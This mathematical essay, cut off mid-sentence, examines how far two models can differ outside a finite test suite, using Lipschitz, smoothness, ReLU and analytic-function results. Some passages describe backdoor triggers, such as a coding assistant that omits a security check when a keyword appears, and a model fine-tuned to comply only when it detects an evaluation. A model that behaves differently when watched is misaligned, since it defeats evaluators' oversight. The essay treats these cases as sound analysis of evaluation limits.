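# Smoothness, analyticity and low complexity as limits on how far two models can differ outside a test suite

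## What does agreement on a finite test suite show by itself?

People who work with machine-learning models often have to decide whether two of them behave alike. A company that compresses a language model to make it cheaper to run wants to know whether the compressed copy still answers like the original. A safety team that has approved one version of a model may need to know whether a retrained version behaves the same way. They usually give both models the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the outputs match, they then draw a conclusion about inputs they haven't tested.

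Numerical analysts and software engineers have long asked how much agreement on a finite set of tests shows about other inputs. The question arises when analysts recover a function from samples and when engineers test a program against a specification. In both fields, the answer depends on what the tester may assume about the models before testing. The tester might assume that outputs change only so fast as inputs change, that the models are formulas of low degree, or that they are short programs. It helps to start with the case where the tester assumes nothing.

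### Two models and their difference

The reference model f defines correct behaviour, and h is the candidate model. The test suite is a finite set of inputs x₁, …, x_N. The models agree on a test when their difference, g = h − f, is zero at that input. The off-test divergence is the largest size of g on inputs outside the suite.

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a finite vocabulary. The network receives each token as a vector called an embedding. It outputs a list of numbers called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule uses them to choose the next token. The logits of f can be subtracted from those of h. A tester who sees only text can still record a 0 for a match and a 1 for a mismatch.

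Suppose that h matches f on all N tests. Without an assumption about h, nothing follows about any other input. For any untested input z and any value v, a function that equals f everywhere except at z, where it equals v, passes every test. The same change can be made at all untested inputs at once, so the off-test divergence can be as large as the outputs allow. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, start from the same observation that a function can take arbitrary values between the samples, so nobody can reconstruct it without further information. Adding tests rules out differences only on the inputs they cover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and a billion tests leave nearly all of them untested.

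Software testers met this problem decades ago in finite state machines, devices that move between a finite number of internal states and emit an output for each input. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that no finite suite is complete by itself. If the longest test is twenty inputs long, a faulty machine can follow the specification for twenty inputs and then deviate from it. Testers therefore declare a "fault domain", the class of machines to which the implementation may belong. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) defines a suite as complete relative to a class when every machine in the class that is not equivalent to the specification fails at least one test.

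Testers have most studied the domain of all machines with at most m states, which Vaandrager and Melse trace to Moore and to a 1964 paper by Hennie. Assuming that the implementation is in this domain does give a guarantee, but the suites grow exponentially in m − n, where n is the number of states in the specification, and one extra yes-or-no variable in the implementation can double its states. Vaandrager and Melse also say that a black-box tester usually has no sensible way to keep m small. Any assumption about neural networks raises the same two questions of how many tests the guarantee needs and whether anyone has grounds to believe the assumption.

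*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the no-assumption result for language models in terms of identification. Good behaviour under a finite evaluation places a model in a class of models that behave alike under that evaluation but may differ arbitrarily elsewhere.

### What random testing adds

A tester can learn something without restricting h by drawing the tests at random. Let D be the distribution from which the inputs come, and let p be the probability that f and h disagree on an input from D. Then N independent tests all agree with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is large, an unbroken run of agreement would be a surprise. To find where the surprise begins, set (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

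N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/N. After N agreeing tests, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 3/N. The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, all N tests would agree less than about one time in twenty.

Medicine has long used this "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. If two models agree on 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03%. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a tester needs 2,996 random queries for a 95% chance of hitting a fault that affects 0.1% of inputs, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

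This bound is useful because it assumes nothing about how h works inside, but it is narrow. In a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 disagreements a day, and the bound doesn't limit how bad each of them is. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tests.

The more serious limit is that the bound holds only for inputs drawn from D. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. The rule can still give a bound for snow if the tester counts only the test drives in snow. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients, and for a subgroup N is the subgroup's own size. If 50 of 10,000 test drives took place in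 snow, agreement on those 50 supports a bound of 3/50, or 6%, for driving in snow. If none did, there would be no bound for snow. More generally, if no set of inputs is more than K times as likely in real use as under D, the bound becomes 3K/N, which is useless once K is comparable to N.

A trigger is a condition on the input under which h stops behaving like f, and it can make K very large. Suppose f is a coding assistant and h is identical except that it leaves out a security check whenever the prompt contains the word "Zanzibar". If one test prompt in a million contains that word, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing the difference. A travel agency on the island would enter such prompts every day. Srivastava describes these cases by the trigger's probability under evaluation and its probability in deployment, and proves lower bounds on the error of any black-box tester when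 the probability under evaluation is small.

### Fooling functions

Certainty about every untested input requires a restriction on h, the difference between the two models. The restriction must rule out fooling functions, which are differences that are zero on all the tests and large somewhere else.

The term "fooling function" comes from the mathematics of recovering functions from samples. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, introduce it with functions on a circle whose values change by no more than the distance travelled along the circle. For any finite set of sample points, this class includes the function whose value at each place is the distance to the nearest sample point. That function is zero at every sample point and peaks in the middle of each gap. Its negative is also in the class and is zero at the same points, so no method that uses only those samples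 can tell the two apart. Krieg and Ullrich show that the size of this fooling function equals the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve from those points. Up to a factor of two, the same holds for every class that is convex and symmetric, meaning that it contains all weighted averages of its members and the negative of each member.

Comparing two models is easier than recovering an unknown function, because the tester already has one of the models, f. The other can be written as h = f + g. The difference g is a fooling function if the restriction permits it and it is zero on every test but not on every input. In that case h passes the suite but differs from f by as much as the maximum of |g|. If no permitted g that is zero on every test exceeds B in absolute value on any input, then every permitted h that passes stays within B of f everywhere. The best bound the restriction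 can give on how far h can differ from f outside the suite is therefore the largest value of |g| over all fooling functions.

Two toy cases show the extremes. If f and h are both straight lines, their difference g is also a straight line, and a line that is zero at two places is zero everywhere, so agreement on two tests proves that f and h are identical. If f and h are merely continuous, g can be a spike of any height that fits between neighbouring tests, so no number of tests gives a bound. People usually state the restriction for the models, but a fooling function is a difference between models and can change faster than either of them. If two functions each change at a rate of at most 1, their difference can change at a rate of 2.

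Spikes can also occur in neural networks. Berner and colleagues study networks with the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Even with a cap on the size of the weights, these networks can produce bumps that are zero outside a small cube, and the cube can be anywhere in the input space. For any finite set of samples, a packing argument shows that some such cube contains none of them. The resulting bounds hold even if each sample is chosen using the answers to earlier ones. In their experiments, Berner and colleagues also traced large errors to spikes in the target network that the samples had missed.

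### Four distinctions that change the answer

Agreement on a test suite can be exact or within a tolerance. Exact agreement is hard to get from large language models, even between two runs of the same model. Computer arithmetic rounds, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the load on the server. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one input to one model 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different outputs. Special software can remove this variation on fixed hardware, but providers run many kinds of hardware. Karvonen and colleagues therefore score how far a provider's outputs differ from those of a trusted reference, and raise an alarm only when the score exceeds a threshold calibrated on honest runs.

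A tolerance, the largest difference on a test that still counts as agreement, enlarges the set of fooling functions, since g now only has to be small on the tests. Even a small tolerance can allow a much larger difference elsewhere. If two straight lines are tested at 0 and 0.01 with a tolerance of 0.001, their difference can be −0.001 at the first test and +0.001 at the second, which makes it 0.199 at 1. With exact agreement on both tests, it would be zero there. Any theorem that assumes exact zeros therefore has to be rechecked when a tolerance is allowed.

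**Average or worst-case difference.** The 3/N rule bounds a frequency, which is a kind of average. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) also assesses differences over a chosen distribution of prompts. It checks whether a commercial service is running the model it advertises by testing statistically whether completions from the service and from a reference copy come from the same distribution. Off-test divergence is the maximum difference, which can be far larger than the average. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 random samples of a function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. A small average limits the maximum only if something rules out narrow spikes.

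The derivation of 3/N assumes that h is fixed before the tests are drawn at random. If whoever builds h has seen the suite, as can happen with a public benchmark, h can store the N correct answers and do anything elsewhere. It is then certain to pass, so the 3/N rule no longer applies.

The builder does not need to know the individual tests if tests are recognisable. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to diverge in equivalent contexts without them. Fresh random tests do not help against such a model if they all contain those signs, because D is then the wrong distribution.

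Guarantees that rest on the absence of fooling functions are more robust here because they cover every h in the permitted class, even one built by an adversary who knows the whole test suite. They don't apply if h is outside that class. This coverage is the main reason to want a structural restriction even though random testing is much easier.

A black-box tester sees only inputs and outputs, while a white-box tester can also read the weights. Srivastava divides black-box testers into passive ones, who draw queries from a fixed distribution, and adaptive ones, who choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Reading the weights may reveal a divergence that no practical number of queries would find. It may also be the only way to check whether h satisfies the restriction that a guarantee depends on. For example, a black-box tester cannot use matching outputs alone to establish a limit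 on how fast h changes, because altering h at a single untested input can break the limit without affecting any test result.

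## How far apart can two Lipschitz models be if they agree on every test?

A Lipschitz bound is the simplest limit on how fast a model's output can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. For example, if a model estimates house prices from floor area alone, with a constant of £2,000 per square metre, adding ten square metres to a house changes the estimate by at most £20,000.

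If the tester knows a Lipschitz constant that holds for both f and h, for example one computed from the weights, agreement on the test suite limits how much the two models can differ at any other input.

### The bound and the two envelopes

Let x be an untested input and t a test. Since f(t) = h(t), the triangle inequality gives

|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(t)| + |h(t) − h(x)| ≤ 2L · dist(x, t).

This is true for every test t, and the nearest one gives the smallest value. Writing dist(x, tests) for the distance from x to the nearest test, the bound becomes

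|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ 2L · dist(x, tests).

The factor of two arises because the models' outputs can move in opposite directions as the input moves away from the test. If the models have different Lipschitz constants, their sum replaces 2L. If the models agree on the tests only to within a tolerance τ, the bound increases by τ at every x, to τ + 2L · dist(x, tests).

The bound can't be made smaller without more information. To see why, let yᵢ be the output that both models give on test xᵢ. An L-Lipschitz function that equals yᵢ at xᵢ can't be above yᵢ + L · dist(x, xᵢ) or below yᵢ − L · dist(x, xᵢ) at any input x. Taking the lowest ceiling and the highest floor over all tests gives two functions:

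U(x) = minᵢ [yᵢ + L · dist(x, xᵢ)] and V(x) = maxᵢ [yᵢ − L · dist(x, xᵢ)].

Mathematicians call these the McShane–Whitney envelopes. Both have Lipschitz constant at most L and match every test, so both are permitted models. If f and h output zero on every test, then U is L · dist(x, tests) and V is its negative. U is then a scaled version of the fooling function that Krieg and Ullrich use. In this case, if f is V and h is U, the models differ by exactly 2L · dist(x, tests) at every input.

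The tester often knows f, which can tighten the bound. Since h must lie between V and U, it can differ from f at x by at most the larger of U(x) − f(x) and f(x) − V(x). Suppose L = 1 and the tests are at 0 and 1. If f is zero everywhere, h can reach 0.5 midway between the tests, which is half the difference the general bound allows. If f(x) = x, f already rises at the maximum rate, so the two envelopes coincide and h must equal f everywhere between the tests. A candidate model can therefore vary most where the reference model is flat.

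A tester can also apply the bound to one input at a time. If L = 1 and a new input is 0.02 from the nearest test, the models differ there by at most 0.04. A guarantee for all inputs requires many more tests, because every input must be close to at least one test.

### How many tests cover a cube?

Let each input be a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, so that the inputs fill the cube [0,1]^d. Measure distance with the maximum metric, in which the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate. To guarantee that f and h differ by at most ε, every input must be within ε/(2L) of a test. The inputs that close to a given test form a small cube with side ε/L and volume (ε/L)^d. The small cubes have to fill a volume of 1, so the suite needs at least

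(L/ε)^d tests.

A regular grid achieves this number whenever L/ε is a whole number. With fewer tests, some input is so far from all of them that the envelopes give two models that agree on the suite but differ there by more than ε.

For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the count is 10 tests for inputs with one coordinate, 100 for two, and 10^10 for ten. At a thousand tests a second, 10^10 tests take about 116 days, and the 10^20 tests needed for twenty coordinates take about three billion years. Overestimating L by a factor of two multiplies the count by 2^d. Richard Bellman called this exponential growth in d the "curse of dimensionality" in 1957.

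A single test at the centre of the cube guarantees that the models differ by at most L, because no input is more than 1/2 from the centre. A better guarantee for the whole cube needs at least 2^d tests. The cube has 2^d corners, and any two are at distance 1, so no test can be closer than 1/2 to more than one corner. With fewer than 2^d tests, some corner is at least 1/2 from every test, and the models can differ by L there. When inputs have thirty coordinates, 2^d is slightly more than a billion, so a billion tests, however well placed, guarantee no more than the one at the centre. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so improving on the single test would take at least 2^784 tests.

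Large differences can also occur across much of the input space. Krieg and Ullrich show this by placing a cube of side (2N)^(−1/d) around each of N tests. Together the cubes fill at most half of the space, and every input outside them is at least half a side from every test. If N is a billion, d = 100 and L = 1, the side is about 0.81, so two models can agree on a billion tests and differ by at least 0.8 on at least half of all inputs. Fresh random tests would almost immediately reveal this difference. The curse applies to guarantees that must hold for every permitted h, including one fitted to the suite.

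Using Euclidean distance doesn't remove the problem. In *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II*, Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2018) study the easier task of estimating a function's average, on domains whose radius grows like √d. They prove that functions with Lipschitz constant L avoid the curse of dimensionality only if L√d tends to zero as d grows. The diagonal of the unit cube has length √d, so L√d is the most that an output can vary over the cube, and the functions that avoid the curse are nearly constant.

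### Does more smoothness help?

The envelopes have sharp kinks, so smoother models might need fewer tests, but smoothness gives no bound without numerical limits on the derivatives. The function that equals exp(−1/(1 − |x|²)) when |x| < 1 and zero elsewhere has derivatives of every order, and a tester can shrink it to fit between the tests and multiply it by any factor. More generally, *Lower bounds for high derivatives of smooth functions with given zeros* (2024) notes that any closed set, including any finite test suite, is the set of zeros of some infinitely differentiable function.

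What helps is a numerical limit on the derivatives, and with a single input variable it helps a great deal. Suppose that g = h − f is zero at k tests in the interval [−1, 1] and that its k-th derivative never exceeds M in absolute value. A standard formula for interpolation error writes g(x) as some value of the k-th derivative, divided by k!, times the product (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x_k). No factor in the product is larger than 2, so

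|g(x)| ≤ M · 2^k / k!.

Ten tests with M = 1 give a bound of 0.0003, wherever in the interval they lie. For two models with Lipschitz constant 1, ten evenly spaced tests give a weaker bound of 0.2. Yomdin (2021), in *Higher derivatives of functions vanishing on a given set*, extends this kind of argument to several variables by running smooth curves through some of the tests and bounding how fast the function can vary along the curves.

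The gain from smoothness shrinks as the number of variables, d, grows. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1959 result by Bakhvalov for functions whose partial derivatives up to order r are at most 1. For a fixed d, estimating the average of such a function to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/r) samples rather than ε^(−d), but the constant in front depends on d. A later bound, which Krieg and Ullrich quote, gives the number of samples as (C · d/ε)^(d/r), where C stays between two positive limits that depend only on r. For any fixed r, the count still grows faster than exponentially with d.

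In their proof, Hinrichs and colleagues turn a kinked fooling function into a smooth one. They draw a ball around each test and start with a function that is zero inside the balls, rises with distance from them and levels off at 1. They then replace its value at each point with its average over a small neighbourhood, and repeat this r times. Each round adds one degree of smoothness, but the limit on the new derivative is larger. The neighbourhoods are small enough that the averages at the tests involve only points inside the balls, so the function stays zero at the tests. In high dimensions, unless there are exponentially many balls, they fill very little of the space and the smoothed function still equals 1 on nearly all of it.

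In 2009, Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski considered even smoother functions on [0,1]^d, which have partial derivatives of every order, with the function and all those derivatives at most 1 in absolute value. Recovering such a function to within any ε below 1 still takes at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ samples, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral (2010) restate the result in *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions*. With any smaller number of samples, the worst-case error is exactly 1, which a tester could guarantee without sampling by guessing zero everywhere.

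Their fooling function is a polynomial built from the sums of m = ⌊d/2⌋ pairs of variables, s₁ = x₁ + x₂, s₂ = x₃ + x₄ and so on. Each sum lies between 0 and 2. There are 2^m products that use each sum at most once. For d = 4, they are 1, s₁, s₂ and s₁s₂. A weighted sum of these products has 2^m free coefficients, and making it zero at one test input gives one linear equation in them. If there are fewer tests than coefficients, the equations have a solution in which some coefficient isn't zero. The fooling function is the weighted sum with those coefficients, scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1.

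The last step is to check the derivatives. With the other sums fixed, the function is linear in s₁ and stays between −1 and 1 as s₁ runs from 0 to 2, so its slope can't exceed 1 in absolute value. The slope is a function of the same kind in the remaining sums, so repeating the argument bounds the absolute value of every mixed derivative across different pairs by 1. Differentiating twice within one pair gives zero. Without the pairing, each variable would run only from 0 to 1 and the slope could be 2.

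For example, take d = 4 and put three tests at the inputs whose coordinates are all 0, all 1/2 and all 1. The function (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2 is zero on all three tests and equals 1 at (1, 1, 0, 0). Given any such function g, the models f = −g and h = g agree on every test but output −1 and 1 at some other input. When inputs have 100 coordinates, such a pair exists for any suite of fewer than 2^50 tests, about 10^15.

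Krieg and Ullrich report a 2017 proof by Kunsch that randomised methods still face the curse of dimensionality when they have to recover these infinitely smooth functions at every input. They also caution that smoothness can sometimes help. The curse disappears for a class in which Vybíral limits a weighted sum of all the derivatives of each order, instead of each derivative separately. How quickly the limits on the derivatives tighten as the dimension d grows matters more than how many derivatives exist.

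The exponential count holds even for simple functions. Fornasier and colleagues describe a fooling function that varies in only one direction. Let the inputs fill the ball of radius 1, and let a be a vector of length 1. The function is 8(a · x − 1/2)³ where a · x is at least 1/2, and zero elsewhere. It equals 1 at x = a, and its slope never exceeds 6, whatever the dimension. It can be nonzero at a test only if the test's direction from the centre of the ball is within 60 degrees of a. The share of directions that close to any given test shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. So unless the suite is exponentially large, some direction a is more than 60 degrees from every test, and the function with that a is zero on the whole suite.

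### What well-placed tests and small derivatives can guarantee

For functions close to polynomials, values on a test suite can bound values elsewhere. In the 1930s, Remez proved an inequality that bounds a polynomial on an interval by its values on part of that interval. *Remez-Type Inequality for Discrete Sets* (Yomdin, 2009) extended this kind of bound to finite sets of points. The Remez constant R of a test suite, for polynomials of degree s, is the smallest number such that if one of these polynomials has absolute value at most 1 on every test, its absolute value is at most R everywhere in the domain. The two straight lines from the earlier example, tested at 0 and 0.01, differ by a polynomial of degree 1. On the interval from 0 to 1, that suite has R = 199, which is why a tolerance of 0.001 grew to 0.199.

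Yomdin (2013), in *Remez-Type Inequality for Smooth Functions*, extends the bound from polynomials to smooth functions by adding a remainder. Suppose that |g| is at most τ on the tests. Let M be a limit on the sum of the absolute values of all its partial derivatives of order s + 1, and let E = M/(s + 1)!. On a ball of radius 1,

max |g| ≤ R(τ + E) + E.

The proof uses Taylor's theorem to approximate g to within E by a polynomial of degree s. The polynomial is at most τ + E in absolute value on the tests, so it is at most R(τ + E) everywhere. Since g differs from the polynomial by at most E, g is at most R(τ + E) + E everywhere. If the models agree exactly on the tests, τ = 0 and the bound is (R + 1)E, which is small if the high derivatives of g are small and the tests are well placed.

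The placement of the tests matters because R is infinite whenever some nonzero polynomial of degree s vanishes on every test. For example, x² + y² − 1/4 is zero everywhere on the circle x² + y² = 1/4, so even a million tests on that circle leave R infinite for degree 2. Yomdin shows that in such cases no limit on the derivatives of order s + 1 and above can bound g. *Smooth rigidity and Remez-type inequalities* (2020) shows that a large enough suite avoids this problem if its tests are suitably far apart. In d dimensions, about (4s)^d · ρ^(1−d) cubes of size ρ are enough to cover the zeros of a polynomial of degree s, so if such a suite has more tests than that, they can't all be zeros of the polynomial. The number of cubes is again exponential in d.

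Yomdin's bound is compatible with Novak and Woźniakowski's result because the remainder is large in high dimensions. If we know only that each partial derivative of g is at most 1, Taylor's theorem around the centre of the unit cube gives a remainder of up to (d/2)^(s+1)/(s + 1)!. For d = 100, this falls below 1 only when the degree s is above 130. A polynomial of that degree in 100 variables has more than 10^60 coefficients, and R is infinite if the suite has fewer tests than that polynomial has coefficients. The method works well for functions of a few variables or functions whose high derivatives are known to be tiny.

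### ReLU networks of bounded size

Practical neural networks might be a tamer class than all smooth functions, since they have a fixed architecture and weights of limited size. Berner and colleagues tested this hope for feed-forward ReLU networks, in which information passes through a fixed sequence of layers. They considered all such networks with d inputs, D layers of width up to 3d and no weight or bias above c in absolute value. To recover every network in this class to within ε = 1/1024 at every input, any method needs at least

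(2 · c^D · (3d)^(D−2))^d samples.

Berner and colleagues write L for the depth, which is D here. Their example has d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, so the networks have seven layers and 15 inputs. The count is about 10^160, and they remark that it exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

This is the cube count (L/ε)^d again, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Every ReLU network is Lipschitz, but a few layers with modest weights can produce a very steep function. The cube count gives the figure of 10^160 when L is about 46 million. Berner and colleagues also used the largest Lipschitz constant the class allows to prove an upper bound on the number of samples, which is about 10^243 in the same example. They suspect that neither bound is the best possible.

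The proof relies on the isolated spikes described earlier, which a network can build from ReLU units. Three units can make a tent over one coordinate, with height 1 at a chosen point and height 0 beyond a chosen distance from it. The network makes one tent for each of the d coordinates, using 3d units, then adds their heights, subtracts d − 1 and applies ReLU once more. At the chosen point the result is d − (d − 1) = 1. If any coordinate is too far from the point, its tent has height 0, so the sum is at most d − 1 and the result is 0. If the weights are limited, a narrower spike has to be lower. Extra layers can make up for the lost height, because each can copy the spike across its 3d units and add the copies with weight c. In the example, each extra layer can multiply the height by 2 · 45 = 90.

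Choosing tests adaptively doesn't help against such a spike. As long as h matches the reference model f on every test, the tester chooses the same tests as if h were f. So an adaptive strategy amounts to a fixed list of tests, and a spike can fit between them. For randomised strategies, Berner and colleagues divide the cube into a grid of possible spike positions, fine enough that at least half of the positions avoid all the samples. If the spike's position is chosen at random, the tester misses it at least half the time.

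Guaranteeing a small average error takes far fewer samples, because a narrow spike barely affects the average. For the average squared error, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) shows the same contrast for functions that small ReLU networks approximate well. Guaranteeing an error of ε at every input takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples, however quickly the approximation improves with network size. If the approximation improves fast enough, guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of ε takes close to the order of ε^(−2) samples in any dimension. For ε = 0.01 and d = 15, ignoring constant factors, these are 10^30 samples and about 10,000 samples.

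Grohs and Voigtlaender also show that common ways of restricting networks don't remove the gap. Their result for the error at every input holds for any limit on the size of individual weights and for every maximum depth of three layers or more. If depth is unlimited, the guaranteed error doesn't shrink like any fixed power of the number of samples. They add that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, makes no qualitative difference.

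Berner and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks. They gave "teacher" networks random weights, sampled their outputs at random inputs and trained "student" networks to reproduce them. They did 8,640 runs, using 40 teachers for each setting, sample sizes from 100 to 100,000, and several student widths, batch sizes and random seeds. The largest error was consistently well above the average error. In one case with 100 samples, it was 0.0027, about 11 times the average of 0.00024. With one input variable, the largest error also seemed to stop improving as they added samples. The experiments show that spikes occur and that training misses them, but they can't confirm exponential growth in d because they used only one or three input variables.

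The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that any given method fails on some network in the class, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether it fails on typical networks. When the comparison is with a particular reference model f, the model that passes the tests but differs from f is f plus a spike, so the class must have room for a network slightly larger than f. The lower bound may no longer apply if the tester knows more about the models, such as that a low-degree polynomial approximates them well. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It is also specific to ReLU networks, which can easily represent a function that is exactly zero outside a small region. Berner and colleagues expect that similar results for other activation functions will require substantially new methods.

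## Does the identity theorem apply to networks with analytic activations?

The spikes that Berner and colleagues built depend on ReLU being exactly zero for every negative input, and analytic activation functions make them impossible. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series near each point of its domain. If the domain is connected (all in one piece), an analytic function that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere. The difference between two analytic models therefore can't be a spike surrounded by a region where the difference is exactly zero.

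Tanh, GELU and SiLU are all analytic. GELU and SiLU are smoothed versions of ReLU that are common in language models. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SiLU is x/(1 + e^(−x)). ReLU isn't analytic, because no power series can reproduce its corner at zero. A function can also have derivatives of every order without being analytic. One example is the bump that equals exp(−1/(1 − |x|²)) for |x| < 1 and zero elsewhere. All its derivatives are zero where |x| = 1, so its power series there is zero, but the bump is positive just inside that edge.

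Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses this to prove that a transformer with analytic activations is jointly analytic in its parameters and input embeddings, provided only that its normalisation layers add a small positive constant before they divide. If f and h are networks of this kind, then g = h − f is analytic and the identity theorem applies to it. But the theorem requires more agreement between f and h than a finite test suite can establish.

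### What the identity theorem requires

Suppose first that g is a function of one input variable, that it is analytic on an interval, and that its zeros accumulate at a point a inside the interval, meaning that every neighbourhood of a contains a zero other than a itself. Then g is zero on the whole interval, by the identity theorem.

To see why, write g near a as a power series in x − a. If the series had a nonzero coefficient, let c_k be the first one. Then

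g(x) = (x − a)^k · (c_k + terms that shrink to zero as x approaches a).

Close to a, the bracket isn't zero, so g has no zeros there except possibly a itself. This contradicts the accumulation of zeros at a, so every coefficient must be zero, and g is zero on a stretch around a. The same argument works at each end of that stretch, so g is zero on the whole interval.

Infinitely many zeros aren't enough if they don't accumulate. The function sin(πx) is zero at every whole number and reaches 1 in between.

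With several variables, the zeros of g can accumulate without g being zero everywhere. For example, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ is zero on an entire line, where every point is an accumulation point, but nowhere else. If the zeros have positive measure, however, g must be zero everywhere. Positive measure means positive area for two variables and positive volume for three. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) proves this using only basic calculus. *The probability of entanglement* (2007) gives a short proof that reduces it to the case of one variable. If g isn't zero everywhere, at any point some derivative of g in some direction is nonzero. Along each nearby line in that direction, g is a nonzero analytic function of one variable, so its zeros are isolated and have total length zero. Adding up these lengths across the lines gives total volume zero.

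Two different analytic models agree only on a set of inputs with zero volume. If the models are fixed first and a tester then draws a single input from a distribution with a density, such as the uniform distribution on a cube, that one test reveals a difference with probability 1, provided that the tester can measure outputs exactly. But the difference may be far too small to see. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the function x^1000 is zero only at x = 0 and rises to 1 at x = 1, but it stays below 10^(−45) on the first nine-tenths of the interval.

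### Analytic fooling functions for any finite suite

A builder who knows the test suite can make the models agree exactly. Let the tests be x₁, …, x_N and let

h(x) = f(x) + c · |x − x₁|² · |x − x₂|² ⋯ |x − x_N|².

Each factor is a sum of squares of coordinate differences, so the added term is a polynomial and therefore analytic. It is zero on every test and nonzero everywhere else, and the builder can choose c as large as they like.

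Although this h isn't a neural network, a tanh network can do the same thing. The builder can add N + 1 tanh units that take the input and feed directly into the output, with input weights chosen so that no unit is a weighted sum of the others. Requiring their combined contribution to be zero on all N tests gives N linear equations in N + 1 output weights. As with Novak and Woźniakowski's polynomials, these equations have a solution other than all zeros. Any multiple of that solution also works, so the contribution away from the tests can be as large as the builder wants.

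With one test at x = 1, for example, the two extra units can be tanh(x) and tanh(2x). Since tanh(1) is about 0.762 and tanh(2) about 0.964, the contribution

c · [0.964 · tanh(x) − 0.762 · tanh(2x)]

is zero at the test, up to rounding in these figures, and approaches 0.2c for large x.

Finitely many tests can usefully bound an analytic g at other points if its overall size is also limited. Hovsepyan (2021), in *On the optimal analytic continuation from discrete data*, works out how large an analytic function of limited overall size can be at one point if it is small at finitely many others. His theorem applies, for example, to power series c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … whose squared coefficients add up to at most 1. With no tests, such a function can reach 1.15 at x = 0.5. If it is zero at −0.2, 0 and 0.2, his formula gives a maximum of 0.12. This bound depends on the size limit as well as on analyticity,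 and it stays above zero for any finite number of tests. Allowing values within a small tolerance of zero at the test points raises the bound slightly, by an amount roughly proportional to the tolerance.

### Sontag's theorem: 2r + 1 exact tests

The extra tanh units make h larger than f, and a longer suite needs more of them. A tester who knows how many parameters h has can rule this out. The main theorem on this comes from control theory. In *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*, Sontag wanted to know how many experiments are enough to determine the unknown constants in a model of a living cell.

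Suppose a family of models has r parameters, its output is analytic in the parameters and the input together, and the inputs form a connected manifold, such as an open cube or all of m-dimensional space. Sontag proves that almost every set of 2r + 1 inputs is then a universal distinguishing set, meaning it separates every pair of parameter settings that any input can separate. The sets that fail have zero volume, so a random draw from a distribution with a density succeeds with probability 1. If f and h both belong to the family and agree exactly on such a set, they agree on every input.

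One of Sontag's examples describes the production of an enzyme and its messenger RNA with five unknown parameters. Measuring the RNA at 11 random times distinguishes any two parameter settings that produce different RNA curves.

The theorem is much stronger than the earlier observation about a single random test, which holds for one pair of models fixed in advance. A universal distinguishing set works for all pairs at once, so it works even if a builder sees the suite before choosing the parameters of h.

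The proof counts dimensions. Let the inputs have m coordinates and let the suite have N tests.

1. A pair of parameter settings is a list of 2r numbers, so the pairs form a space of dimension 2r.
2. If some input separates a given pair, the difference between their outputs is a nonzero analytic function of the input. By the identity theorem, the inputs on which the pair agrees have dimension at most m − 1.
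3. A suite on which the pair agrees must take all N tests from that thin set, so the suites that fail for this pair have dimension at most N(m − 1).
4. Taking all the pairs together adds at most 2r dimensions, so the suites that fail for some pair have dimension at most Nm − N + 2r.

The space of all suites has dimension Nm. Pairs contribute 2r dimensions to the set of failing suites, and each test removes one. With N = 2r + 1 tests, the failing suites therefore have dimension at most Nm − 1, so they have zero volume. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) extends this kind of count to a broader class of functions, using D + 1 random choices when the cases to separate have dimension D.

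Particular families may need fewer tests. Straight lines have two parameters, so the theorem asks for five tests, but two are enough. In general the number can't be reduced. Sontag gives a family with a single parameter a > 0, whose members are the curves

cos(a) + u · sin(a) + u² · e^a · sin(2a)

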